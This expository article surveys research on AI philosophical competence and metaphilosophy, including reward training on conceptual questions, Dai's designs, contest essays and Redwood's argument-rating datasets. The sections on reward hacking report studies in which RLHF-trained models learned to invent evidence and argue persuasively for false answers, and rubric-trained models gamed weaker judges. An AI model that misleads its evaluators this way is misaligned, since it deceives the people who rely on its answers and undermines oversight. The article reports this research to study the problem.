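# Research agendas for AI philosophical competence and metaphilosophy

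## Philosophical competence and why it is hard to train

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), philosophical competence is the ability and disposition to reason well about questions that have no agreed method for settling them, such as whether insects can suffer or how much the present generation owes to people not yet born. A system that could find the flaw in a bad argument but usually agrees with whoever is asking is not competent in this sense, because it lacks the disposition. A small group of researchers wants AI developers to treat philosophical competence as a goal in its own right, because they doubt that general progress in AI will produce it. Some of them also work on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is, how it makes progress and what counts as doing it well.

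The questions at issue are conceptual. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines a conceptual question as one where people have neither realistic access to the true answer nor a widely accepted method for reaching it, but can make progress by considering and debating arguments. One of its examples is whether humans have free will. A checkable question has an answer that a proof, test or observation can confirm, such as whether a certain chemical can cause cancer. Many practical problems involve both kinds of question. Someone designing a voting system can prove whether a given set of axioms is consistent, but which properties a voting rule ought to have is a conceptual question.

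Checkable questions can be extremely hard. In September 2025, Cooper and colleagues listed the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, among their standard examples of questions that are not conceptual. At that time, nobody had proved or disproved it.

### Where the reward comes from

Developers first train a language model to predict a huge body of text, which presumably contains good philosophy and a lot of bad philosophy. They then train it further by reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers to a question, some procedure gives each answer a score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. What the model gets better at depends on where the score comes from.

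A short script can compare a model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, and a developer can check a program by running a set of tests. The tests may miss a bug, but the scores are easy to compute and consistent, and a wrong answer to the mathematics problem gets no credit for being fluent. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) calls training on such scores highly effective in mathematics and coding.

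A script cannot mark an essay on population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes containing different numbers of people. Such an essay might be about whether a vast population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a small population of very happy people. The developer can instead ask people to rank several essays and reward the model for producing the kind they prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used roughly this method to teach its early models to follow instructions. Human raters are too slow and expensive to score every answer during training, so a second model, the reward model, usually learns to imitate their judgements and scores the answers in their place.

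The method gives raters more of what they like. Ouyang and colleagues' raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Raters' preferences are close to what the developer wants when the task is a polite email. But a rating of the population essay is one person's opinion on a question that divides moral philosophers, and a rater who finds a conclusion repellent may mark down a good argument for it.

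A newer method breaks the opinion into parts by having the developer write a rubric, a list of criteria for each question, and another language model check which criteria an answer meets. The rubric makes it easier to see why an answer got its score, but someone still has to choose the criteria, and on a conceptual question that choice is open to dispute.

The difference in feedback affects models' abilities. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, write that models are typically worse at tasks nobody can verify by experiment or mathematics. They cite a report by the evaluator METR that describes AI agents as exceptionally strong on problems where progress is easy to verify and the agent can try many approaches.

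### Philosophy that looks good

Cooper and colleagues' 2025 collection includes the following argument. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Both premises look descriptive but the conclusion is a moral claim, so the argument seems to derive an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers think is impossible.

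A critic replies that the premise about what Aunt Dahlia believes already contains an "ought". But a report that somebody holds a belief is a description, whatever the belief is about. The moral claim is in the other premise, since anyone who calls all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs. Three human experts rated the reply's strength at 0, 0 and 0.1 out of 1, while Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9. Because the reply sounds right, a rater in a hurry could easily make the same mistake, and a model trained on that rater's scores would be rewarded for repeating it.

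*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a simple formula for the trouble. A judge's score *J* is a sum:

*J* = *r* + *B* + *ε*

Here *r* is the true quality of the answer, *B* is the judge's bias (towards long or flattering answers, say) and *ε* is random noise. Training pushes *J* up, which it can do by raising *r* or *B*. Reward hacking happens when the gains build up in *B*. Averaging over many ratings tends to cancel out noise but not a bias that the raters share, and collecting more ratings from the same people only teaches the reward model to reproduce that bias more faithfully.

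*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect on human judges. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training on ratings just described. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then paid people to judge the outputs. Judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. After the models were trained, judges approved answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often, depending on the reward model, and programs 14 points more often, but correctness barely improved. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The question-answering model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for false answers, though nobody had trained it to deceive.

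These were small models by today's standards, and three minutes is not long to assess an argument about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). But Mahmoud and colleagues found something similar in 2026 with AI judges using rubrics on medical and science questions. They compared the judge used in training with a panel of three stronger models. With a weak judge in medicine, the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

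The problem persisted even with the stronger judge. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original model. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A philosophy essay could similarly satisfy a checklist by mentioning every well-known objection without working out whether any of them succeeds.

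Wen and colleagues could measure the gap between approval and correctness because every question in their test had a known answer. Mahmoud and colleagues had no answer key for open-ended answers, but they could compare a stronger panel's verdicts with those of human graders in medicine and science. An essay on free will has no answer key, and a stronger panel might share the weaker judge's mistakes. The gap could widen through months of training while every available score went up. In a discussion hosted by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, participants asked whether people could tell if an AI system had become superhuman at philosophy.

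AI developers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let people, with AI help, supervise work they could not judge unaided. For example, one AI system might list suspected bugs in another's program for a person to check. Such help could also improve people's judgements of philosophy, but it is hard to find out whether it does. Researchers who test the method on programs can check the person's verdict by running the program, but they have no comparable way to check a verdict on an essay on free will.

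Philosophical judgement is still not arbitrary. The experts nearly agreed about the reply to Aunt Dahlia's argument, and Cooper and colleagues built their collection of expert-rated arguments on the view that people can often assess an argument while disagreeing about its conclusion. But agreement among a few careful experts is slow to obtain and gives much weaker assurance than a proof.

### The contrast with mathematics

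Mathematicians can use computers to check proofs. In the programming language Lean, a person or an AI system can write a proof explicitly enough for a small core program, the kernel, to check each step using basic logical axioms. The kernel rejects the proof if it finds a gap.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the proof, at about 17 million lines of Lean code, is far too long for any human to digest. Members of the Lean community certified it within a day. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they ran several independent checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept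 an incorrect proof. In September, OpenAI had also written out its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, in Lean, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted.

The Oxford mathematician James Maynard observed that no human yet fully understands the Riemann proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof's Lean certificate is still valid. This matters for training because Lean can grade a proof that no living mathematician fully understands, and persuasive prose around a faulty proof won't change the grade. By contrast, the grade on a philosophical essay is only as good as the person or model that gives it.

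In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, computer engineer Wei Dai describes philosophy as in a sense the opposite of mathematics. A proof settles a mathematical debate, perhaps after another round or two of finding and fixing flaws. He suggests there may be no fixed number of rounds that would settle every philosophical problem.

Translating philosophy into Lean would not supply the missing checker. Aunt Dahlia's argument is logically valid, so Lean would accept it. Its mistake is to treat "all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true" as a mere description, which a reader can see only by thinking about what the sentence means. The Riemann proof also needed this general kind of check, because the certifiers had to confirm that Alpöge had proved the right theorem. They could compare his statement with one already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, but there is no agreed formal statement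 of what makes one population better than another to use for such a comparison.

### Good intentions and bad reasoning

Much research on AI safety aims at intent alignment, which means making an AI system try to do what its operators want, whatever the quality of its moral or philosophical judgement. An intent-aligned system could still reason badly about philosophy. Suppose a government asks such a system how to weigh the interests of future people against those of people alive now. The system sincerely tries to help, but its training rewarded arguments that raters found convincing, so it gives the officials a convincing argument with a false premise. The officials asked because they did not know the answer, so they are badly placed to notice the error. The system would correct the error if it recognised it, but it lacks the philosophical skill to do so.

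Dai has warned for several years that AI could turn out "differentially bad at philosophy", because philosophy lacks the plentiful data and fast feedback that help AI elsewhere. His worse fear is that AI will slow philosophy down, because systems will be better at producing plausible arguments and convincing people of them than at making real progress. This is an inference from how training works, but Dai has also noted that AI might speed up philosophy more than science, because philosophers do not have to wait for experimental results.

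Researchers therefore disagree about whether philosophical skill should be a research target or will come as a by-product of general intelligence. The pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, takes the second possibility seriously but could see things going either way. The success in mathematics does not settle the question. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the intelligence behind the Riemann proof may not extend very far beyond abstract domains like mathematics and coding. Few people have worked on the question. In 2023 Dai asked, in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, why virtually nobody else was interested in it, even as money and talent flowed into other areas of AI safety.

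Those who do want a target have proposed quite different kinds of work. Metaphilosophers try to describe what people are doing when they reason well about open questions, so that developers have something definite to build. Other researchers measure how well models judge arguments. Some look for a substitute for the reward that an answer key would provide in training. Philosophers might grade one generation of AI systems, which would then grade the next, or developers might identify which rules for forming beliefs do best on checkable questions and trust those rules on conceptual ones. In debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides of a question before a weaker judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors. Researchers working on moral competence want models to reach acceptable moral verdicts because of the relevant moral considerations, rather than by imitation or luck. The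 philosopher Joe Carlsmith wants AI systems to extend human concepts and values to new cases in ways humans would endorse on reflection, which he calls human-like philosophy. Still others would leave the conclusions to human philosophers and use AI to help them find objections and test their arguments.

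## Working out what philosophy is before building it into AI

Dai made the practical case for metaphilosophy in *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013), an essay about building a superintelligent AI that would bring about the best possible future. Such a system would have to know which futures are most valuable, and Dai thought this would require fully solving moral philosophy. Moral philosophy depends on other open questions, such as what consciousness is. The system would also need sound theories of knowledge and rational choice, or it could keep making the same bad decisions forever. Together these problems cover all the major areas of philosophy.

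Dai saw three ways to deal with them, though he expected that a real design might mix all three.

### Three designs

In what Dai called normative AI, the builders solve the philosophical problems themselves and write the answers into the system, which then applies them. But philosophers have worked on some of these problems for centuries without settling them. The builders would also have to foresee every philosophical problem the system might face. Dai could name a few, such as what to do about agents that can copy themselves. If the builders had written in a rule that every person gets one vote, somebody could win elections by running a million copies of himself. Dai worried more about the problems nobody had thought of yet.

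In the black-box design, the AI gives philosophical questions to one or more human philosophers, or detailed simulations of them, and acts on their answers. The builders don't need to know what "doing philosophy" consists of, but a process they don't understand is hard to test or debug. In some versions, including one by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, the AI would also need superhuman power before it could get any philosophical answers. Nobody could safely test such a system beforehand, and Dai saw no clear reason why it wouldn't cause a disaster while it was powerful but still philosophically ignorant.

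A reader replied that people could develop the brain simulations themselves and test them in the ordinary way. The AI would only have to care about a program's output, and engineers could check this with simpler programs that they fully understood. Dai said he had misunderstood the proposal, but he still objected that AI loosely inspired by the brain would probably arrive before faithful simulations of particular people, so a project that waited for the simulations would come too late. Events so far support his prediction, since the leading AI systems of 2026 are language models, not simulated people.

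The white-box design requires its builders to understand philosophy well enough to write it down as an algorithm. The system would then answer questions by steps that the builders can inspect. This would avoid the main faults of the other designs, because the procedure could handle problems that nobody had foreseen and people could test it. But nobody has such a specification. Dai thought this might still be the most promising design. He saw no strong evidence that writing a specification was beyond human ability, since so few people had tried, but he also saw no clear hints about how to proceed. He concluded that people would probably have to become significantly smarter before they could solve these problems with confidence.

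Today's language models come closest to Dai's black box, because developers train them on what philosophers wrote without understanding how the philosophers reasoned. But the models have only the philosophers' writings, while the black box would contain the philosophers themselves, who could go on thinking.

### Dai's account of philosophy

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai tries to describe what people are doing when they do philosophy. He starts from the idea that philosophy is how people try to answer confusing questions when they have no established method for doing so.

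Dai explains the confusion with an idea from machine learning. A model can do well on cases like those it was trained on but badly on out-of-distribution cases, which differ from its training data. Dai says that models extrapolate to such cases essentially at random. People also make mistakes there, but they sometimes notice that a case is strange and feel confused instead of confidently answering from habit. He gives the example of whether moral concern should extend to insects or to reinforcement learning algorithms. Most people learned their moral habits from dealing with other people and a few familiar animals, so they have little reason to trust any answer they may reach about an algorithm from habit. Philosophical reasoning might let them extend their views to the new case in a principled way.

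One reader thought ordinary statistics could explain the confusion. Someone who sees a coin land heads 1,000 times becomes nearly certain that it always will. A single tail makes them much less sure, and their confusion is a signal to explore more before betting again. If this is right, an AI system could learn to notice strange cases without any theory of philosophy. But that person can learn more by flipping the coin again, whereas no similar observation would tell anyone how much an insect's suffering matters.

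Dai also describes philosophy as slow, general-purpose problem solving. He knows of no reason to think it can't work on every kind of problem, but a person can spend a lifetime on one question without becoming very confident in the answer. This slowness explains why new situations remain dangerous for people even though they seem to have a general way of handling them. It also makes philosophy most useful for finding faster methods. For example, philosophers worked on scientific method and logic instead of tackling scientific and mathematical problems one at a time. Metaphilosophy would similarly look for faster ways to solve philosophical problems.

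He compares philosophy to a theoretical computer described by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, prints its answer and stops. Schmidhuber's version can change what it has already printed. It solves a problem if it eventually stops making changes and the final output is correct, even if the machine runs forever. Someone watching can never be sure that the current output is final. Philosophers likewise keep changing their minds as new arguments arrive. If the comparison is right, a developer who rewards a model for today's best answer may be rewarding an answer that a later argument will overturn. The comparison assumes that philosophers would eventually settle on correct answers, and their record so far doesn't show that.

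Developers could try training a model on the visible behaviour of people doing philosophy. Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing new ideas and arguments, evaluating existing ones, and changing how one proposes and evaluates in response to what one has read and thought. Developers could train a model only to evaluate, then search for the arguments it scores highest. Dai thinks this has some chance of working, but he can't see how anyone could be confident that leaving out the other two activities is safe. He expects both to be very hard to learn from data, because there are too few examples of people proposing new ideas and the changes in how philosophers think happen inside their heads.

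A model trained to evaluate moral arguments as educated Europeans did in 1600 might have given low marks to arguments against slavery that later generations found compelling. Europeans later changed their standards, but a fixed evaluator would have kept the old ones. Proposing arguments looks more feasible than it did when Dai wrote in 2019, since language models can now produce thousands of them, but someone still has to find the good ones.

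Another reader suggested building a series of successively better models of philosophy. Researchers would check them against each other and against human reasoning held back from training, then act only on answers that were acceptable under most of the models. Dai replied that this could easily miss errors nobody knew to test for, including whole classes of philosophical problems nobody had yet recognised. Dai wants people to understand what doing philosophy consists of at least as well as they now understand this for mathematics or science.

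### Philosophy as dividing up a subject

In 2024, AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, ran an essay contest on automating wisdom and philosophy, which drew 90 entries, according to its *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. Rudolf Laine won the top prize of $7,000 and Thane Ruthenis the second prize of $6,000, both with essays that tried to define what developers would be automating. Chris Leong, who won $4,000, compared four ways of training a wise AI system. One was to work out the principles of wisdom first, but he favoured training a system to imitate people whom its developers consider wise.

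In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Ruthenis argues that the core of philosophy is finding new ontologies. By an ontology he means a small set of concepts that divides a subject into parts that people can study separately. A chemist who works with atoms, molecules and reactions, for example, doesn't need training in psychology. This explains why successful philosophy tends to stop being called philosophy. Once natural philosophers had found good concepts for matter and motion, physicists could work with those concepts and leave the wider questions alone.

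A good ontology has to work across the whole subject. Early chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. Some materials lost weight when they burned, which implied that phlogiston had positive weight, but metals gained weight, which implied that it had negative weight. Chemists could adjust the idea to fit each result, but no single version fitted them all.

Ruthenis turns this into mathematics with an idea from the researcher John Wentworth. Let *L* be a set of detailed facts *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on, and let *H* be a summary of them. A good summary satisfies, at least approximately,

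*P*(*L*ᵢ | all the other *L*s, *H*) = *P*(*L*ᵢ | *H*)

Once you know the summary, you learn nothing more about any one detail from the others. One of Ruthenis's examples is a spinning gear. You can infer a lot about the speed of the other pieces from the speed of one small piece, but if you already know how fast the whole gear is turning, measuring another piece adds almost nothing.

Ruthenis applies the same idea to ethics, where the details are moral feelings and the summary is the value behind them. Suppose Anna thinks stealing is wrong, and a researcher considers it equally likely that she cares about fairness or only fears punishment. The researcher asks her about thefts that nobody could detect. Anna will condemn each such theft with a probability of 90% if she cares about fairness, and 10% if she only fears punishment. Before she answers, the researcher expects her to condemn any given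 theft with a probability of 50%. After she condemns one, the probability for the next rises to 82%. If the researcher had known all along that she cares about fairness, the probability would have been 90% both before and after her first answer. Her concern for fairness is therefore a good summary of her verdicts in his sense.

A developer could try to train a model this way by collecting verdicts on thousands of cases from thousands of people and having the model propose a short list of values. A script would then reward the model for lists that left few connections among the verdicts unexplained. No rater would have to decide whether an essay was convincing, so the model would get no reward for fluent writing.

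The score would reward an accurate description of what people think, whether or not they are right. If nearly everyone in the survey ignored the suffering of insects, the model would be rewarded for summarising their verdicts as "insects don't matter", reproducing a shared bias that a philosopher might want to question. Ruthenis recognises that choosing the data involves an "ought", for example when a society leaves out the values of violent criminals in working out what it should strive for. He treats this as a decision about what to put into *L*, after which the work is purely descriptive. But then the developer has to settle the disputed moral question before training starts, and the formula doesn't help with that.

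The formula also would not detect the error in the Aunt Dahlia argument, which depends on what one premise means. It could perhaps guide training in one skill, finding useful concepts in subjects with plenty of data.

The contest's judges had similar doubts. In comments published by AI Impacts, the philosopher David Manley wrote that Ruthenis had defined one thing philosophers characteristically do, and that other theorists do it too. Physicists, for example, ask whether strings are among the basic constituents of the world, while philosophers of physics tend to ask how rival theories relate to reality when no experiment could decide between them. Manley also wondered how the formula applies when the details are rival descriptions of the same tree, each giving it a different number of leaves. If one description is true, the others must be false, so they cannot be independent. The formula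 makes more sense when the details are different trees, or different parts of one tree. Another judge, Linh Chi Nguyen, found many interesting ideas in the essay but thought Ruthenis often stated his claims without arguing for them.

In 2024, Ruthenis thought that language models could apply existing concepts but could not find new ones, and so would be no good at any kind of philosophical reasoning. Working out how a reactor fault would affect nuclear policy, for example, can take great skill, but it uses concepts that people already have. The Riemann proof makes it much harder to believe that models are limited to what people have already worked out, although it isn't yet clear how many new concepts the proof contains.

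### Wisdom as stored experience

Laine's essays are about wisdom, which he connects with amortised optimisation. A chess program that examines millions of continuations before each move uses direct optimisation, because it searches for an answer on the spot. An experienced player who recognises the position and plays what has worked before uses amortised optimisation, which applies the results of past experience and computation. In the summary that AI Impacts published, Laine argues that a lot of wisdom is amortised optimisation. Language models are also products of amortised optimisation, because training distils a huge body of past writing, although people can also use them to search for new answers.

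Stored experience is most useful when the world changes slowly. If AI speeds up change, Laine expects it to matter less relative to fresh search, though he doubts it will ever become irrelevant. He also thinks AI could help people avoid some large strategic mistakes by simulating the results of their plans. He is less hopeful about mistakes that come from having the wrong framework, which are close to the unfamiliar cases that worry Dai, where past experience can mislead.

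Manley objected that amortised optimisation doesn't distinguish wise from unwise behaviour. An arrow-maker may follow a traditional method because she knows that it reflects generations of trial and error and that she is unlikely to do better from scratch. Another may copy harmful customs out of superstition. Both rely on stored experience, but only the first has thought about whether it deserves her trust. Some ideas also survive just because they spread easily. An AI system could therefore absorb a great deal of human tradition without learning which parts to reject. Manley also questioned whether anyone should want AI systems whose apparently deep insights come without reasons that people can check.

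He thought Ruthenis had drawn a finer distinction. For Ruthenis, wisdom is a second layer of judgement that predicts how well a way of thinking will work. For example, someone is reading a novel at one in the morning and has to get up early. She reasons that fifteen more minutes would do no harm, reads another chapter, and repeats this reasoning until 6:40. When she is in the same position a week later, the wise response is to remember how that reasoning turned out and go to bed.

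Developers could train something like this on checkable questions by rewarding a model for predicting which of its answers are wrong. But the reader of the novel learned from an exhausting morning, and a model that reasons badly about free will gets no similar feedback.

### If philosophy is like other sciences

Timothy Williamson, a former Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, thinks philosophy is much less unusual than most people believe. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a blog post from April 2026, explains his view and applies it to AI. Williamson considers philosophy a science, though not a natural science, much as mathematics is a science without experiments. Its methods differ from those of other sciences no more than those sciences' methods differ from one another. Theoretical physics may even be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics. In his view,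 philosophy progresses mostly through small contributions from thousands of researchers, some great and some mediocre, rather than through breakthroughs by a few visionaries.

If he is right, AI systems that can automate the natural and formal sciences should be able to automate philosophy too. Developers could set many copies of a model to work on small parts of a philosophical problem at once, as they might in chemistry. Dai instead predicts a gap between AI's abilities in science and in philosophy. He thinks people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that the methods look quite different, so he would find it suspicious if the same AI techniques worked equally well for both. The post's author leans towards Dai's view, without much confidence.

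A reply to the post asks why, if philosophy is just another science, there is nothing like Solomonoff induction for it. Solomonoff induction is a mathematical ideal of learning from evidence. It weights every computer program that could have produced the observations so far, halving the weight for each extra bit of length, and uses the weighted programs to predict the next observation. Logic and set theory similarly describe ideal mathematics. The reply calls these formalisations far from perfect but says that nothing even remotely like them exists for philosophy. It argues that a better understanding of mathematics and science helps people make faster progress in those fields and improve AI's abilities in them.

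This is convincing for mathematics. Lean can check a proof only because logicians worked out precisely what a proof is. It is less convincing for natural science, because no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, and for centuries before anyone had thought of it, scientists made progress by using experiments to correct their mistakes.

The argument from Williamson's view to automation also has a gap. Even if philosophers and scientists reason in similar ways, developers may be much better at training a model for science, because they can check more of its answers. A model that does better in chemistry than in ethics would therefore not refute Williamson. A more informative test would compare philosophy with parts of science where evidence is also scarce, such as theories in physics that nobody can yet test. Williamson's view suggests that models should do about as well in both,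 so if they did much worse in philosophy, that would support Dai.

Williamson also denies that philosophers mainly study words or concepts. He thinks someone who works on the theory of knowledge studies knowledge itself, just as an ornithologist studies birds and not the word "bird". A reader of Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* defended the opposite view, that philosophy is conceptual analysis, in which philosophers propose definitions and test them against imagined cases. For example, most people would still call a bird a raven if it had dark grey feathers but otherwise looked like one, so being black is not part of the concept. To do conceptual analysis, an AI system would need to apply its concepts to imagined situations and propose definitions with some creativity. The reader thought a sufficiently general system could do this without learning philosophy from people, perhaps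 better than people can.

Dai asked what such a system should do when people's intuitions conflict, as they do about Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a very reliable predictor offers you a closed box and an open box that contains $1,000. It has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take just that box. Some philosophers would take only the closed box, because people who do so usually end up rich. Others would take both, because their choice can't change what is already in the closed box. The reader suspected that the two groups were answering slightly different questions, one about the best choice now and the other about the best general rule for choosing. That might dissolve the disagreement, but an AI system facing the boxes would still have to decide which question to act on.

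### Whether the subject is too broad

Connor Leahy, who was building an AI company at the time, raised a more basic objection in the same discussion. He called the concept of metaphilosophy "hopelessly broad", because anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem arrives at it by definition. He wrote that someone who uses a category containing everything is usually confused. He argued that people reason badly in long abstract chains without regular contact with reality, and he expected to learn more about philosophy by building a company than by thought alone. He also doubted that there is a correct way to do philosophy.

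Dai replied by asking which philosophical questions building a company would clarify and whether anyone had succeeded that way before, but he didn't directly address the charge of breadth. He agreed that there might be no correct way to do philosophy and wished more people would study that possibility. Leahy answered that questions about why people do things are empirical, and that physicists build particle accelerators because they need evidence to test their ideas. Leahy's point is a good reason to study institutions by running one, but it is hard to see what experience would settle a question in population ethics.

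Elsewhere in the discussion, Dai described a narrower goal: a theory of how philosophical reasoning ought to work, just as decision theory is about how people ought to choose. Developers could use it to build AI systems that reason better than human philosophers, and people who accepted the theory would have grounds to trust those systems. Dai wrote that a simple and complete framework would be nice, but he would take whatever he could get.

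This narrows the subject, but people would still have to recognise a correct theory. Dai believes that people often can't recognise good philosophy, and he gives the example that many professional philosophers favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Those philosophers might well reject a correct theory of good reasoning because it implies that they should leave the $1,000 behind.

Other participants proposed smaller starting points. One would begin with a set of interesting questions and see later whether they belong together. Another would first develop a mathematical theory of agents, then study how those agents would reason about philosophical questions. Dai's own division of philosophical reasoning into proposing, evaluating and changing suggests another option, which is to ask people to rate particular arguments and compare a model's ratings with theirs. Researchers can do this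 without first agreeing on what philosophy is.

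## Measuring how well models judge arguments

Cooper and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worked with Anthropic to build a test of this kind and two related ones. They hope AI systems will help people govern and align more advanced AI. Much of that work depends on arguments that no experiment can settle, so the team wants models to become good at this kind of reasoning before they acquire dangerous abilities. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) argues that this would backfire because weakness in such reasoning is a large part of what keeps current AI systems safe.

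### Grading arguments instead of conclusions

Conceptual questions have no answer key, so the team asks models to judge particular arguments. Cooper and colleagues (2025) suggest that people disagree less about how good an argument is than about whether a conclusion is true, and that people can judge an argument more easily when they can see what it responds to.

Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, which says that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Bob objects that the theory fails when the total is infinite. For instance, if the universe already contains infinite well-being, helping one more person doesn't increase the total. His objection is sensible if Alice hasn't considered infinity, but almost irrelevant if she has said she is only talking about finite amounts. People can agree on this whether or not they are utilitarians.

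As evidence that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, the paper says that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet both sides often recognise the same arguments as important, and that textbooks mostly teach arguments. It offers no theoretical proof.

The team also assumes that judging arguments helps people reach conclusions. This seems right but incomplete, because a debate can contain strong arguments on both sides, which someone then has to weigh against each other. A model could give every argument a sensible score and still weigh them badly.

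### How experts score a critique

The team's main dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), contains 560 texts that defend a position and 1,461 critiques of those texts. The topics include ethics, philosophy of mind, politics, decision theory and AI safety. Experts have produced 2,140 sets of ratings for the critiques. The experiments in the 2025 paper used an earlier version with 951 critiques and 1,458 sets of ratings.

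Experts give each critique seven scores, each from 0 to 1. The table below gives the scores for two critiques of the argument about Aunt Dahlia. The weak one is the mistaken reply that the premise about her belief already contains an "ought". The strong one is that the "ought" is in the premise that all her beliefs are true.

| Rating | What it measures | Weak critique: three experts | Weak critique: Claude Opus 4 | Strong critique: three experts |
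|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.9 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
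| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

Both critiques attack something the argument needs, and both are clear and concise. A judge who looked only at the topic and the writing would give them about the same score. To tell them apart, a judge has to see that reporting a belief is different from endorsing it.

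In its written reasoning, Opus 4 noted the fact that defeats the weak critique, which is that the premise about Aunt Dahlia's belief is "grammatically descriptive". But it then wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content" and gave the critique nearly full marks. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong verdict without much thought. When they included examples of rated critiques in the prompt, models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some of these mistakes.

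The scores for centrality and strength have a numerical meaning. Suppose someone argues that a policy will work if either of two independent things happens, each with a probability of 50%. The policy has a 75% chance of working. A critic who rules out one of the two things reduces that chance by a third, to 50%, so the centrality of the attack is about 1/3. If the critic only halves the probability of that thing happening, the strength is 0.5. Multiplying centrality by strength gives 1/6, and the policy's chance of working falls by a sixth, from 75% to 62.5%.

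Experts often can't agree on how to score centrality and strength separately, because it is unclear which claim a critique is attacking. They therefore compare only the product of the two scores.

The scoring rules also give no credit for some common ways of sounding convincing. A critique that says only that the author hasn't justified their claims normally gets no credit for strength. Saying that most philosophers reject the author's view doesn't earn credit either, because it gives no reason to think those philosophers are right.

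Rating one critique takes at least several minutes and sometimes more than half an hour, according to the team's release note, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*.

To score a model, the team asks it to rate the same critiques. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the LMCA score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A model can rate more generously than the experts and still score 100, as long as the differences between its ratings are proportional to the differences between theirs. For example, if experts give three critiques 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, a model that gives them 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8 scores 100.

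The choice of measure affects how well models seem to do. When Cooper and colleagues averaged the squared errors in the earlier dataset, only a few leading models did better than a judge who gave every critique the same score, a little over 0.3. Such a judge would have learned only the average quality of the critiques, and would get no credit if scored by correlation.

LMCA can also test how well models write critiques. One model writes a new critique of a position, and another model rates it after seeing the scoring rules and the experts' ratings of other critiques of the same position. The team says these ratings are fairly accurate but doesn't yet count them in its overall index.

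### Consistency and decision theory

The second dataset, ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), measures whether a model's answers to different questions fit together. Suppose a model says there is a 30% chance that insects are conscious. In a separate conversation, it says there is a 40% chance that insects are conscious and can suffer. These answers break a basic rule of probability:

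*P*(*A*) ≥ *P*(*A* and *B*)

The claim "insects are conscious and can suffer" can't be more probable than "insects are conscious", because the first claim entails the second. If a model rates the first as more probable, we can tell it has made a mistake without knowing anything about insects.

Models wrote nearly 14,000 consistency tests of 18 types for ACCoRD, some about probabilities and others about preferences. After automated filtering, the researchers checked and approved 567 tests, and only those count towards the index.

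Consistent answers can still be wrong. A model could be certain that stones feel pain and pass every test, if it also accepted everything that follows from that. A model could also satisfy the rule above by answering 50% to every question. ACCoRD is therefore better at exposing bad reasoning than at confirming good reasoning. Cooper and colleagues mostly use it that way, and say that if a model is inconsistent on a set of questions, people shouldn't trust its reasoning about them by default.

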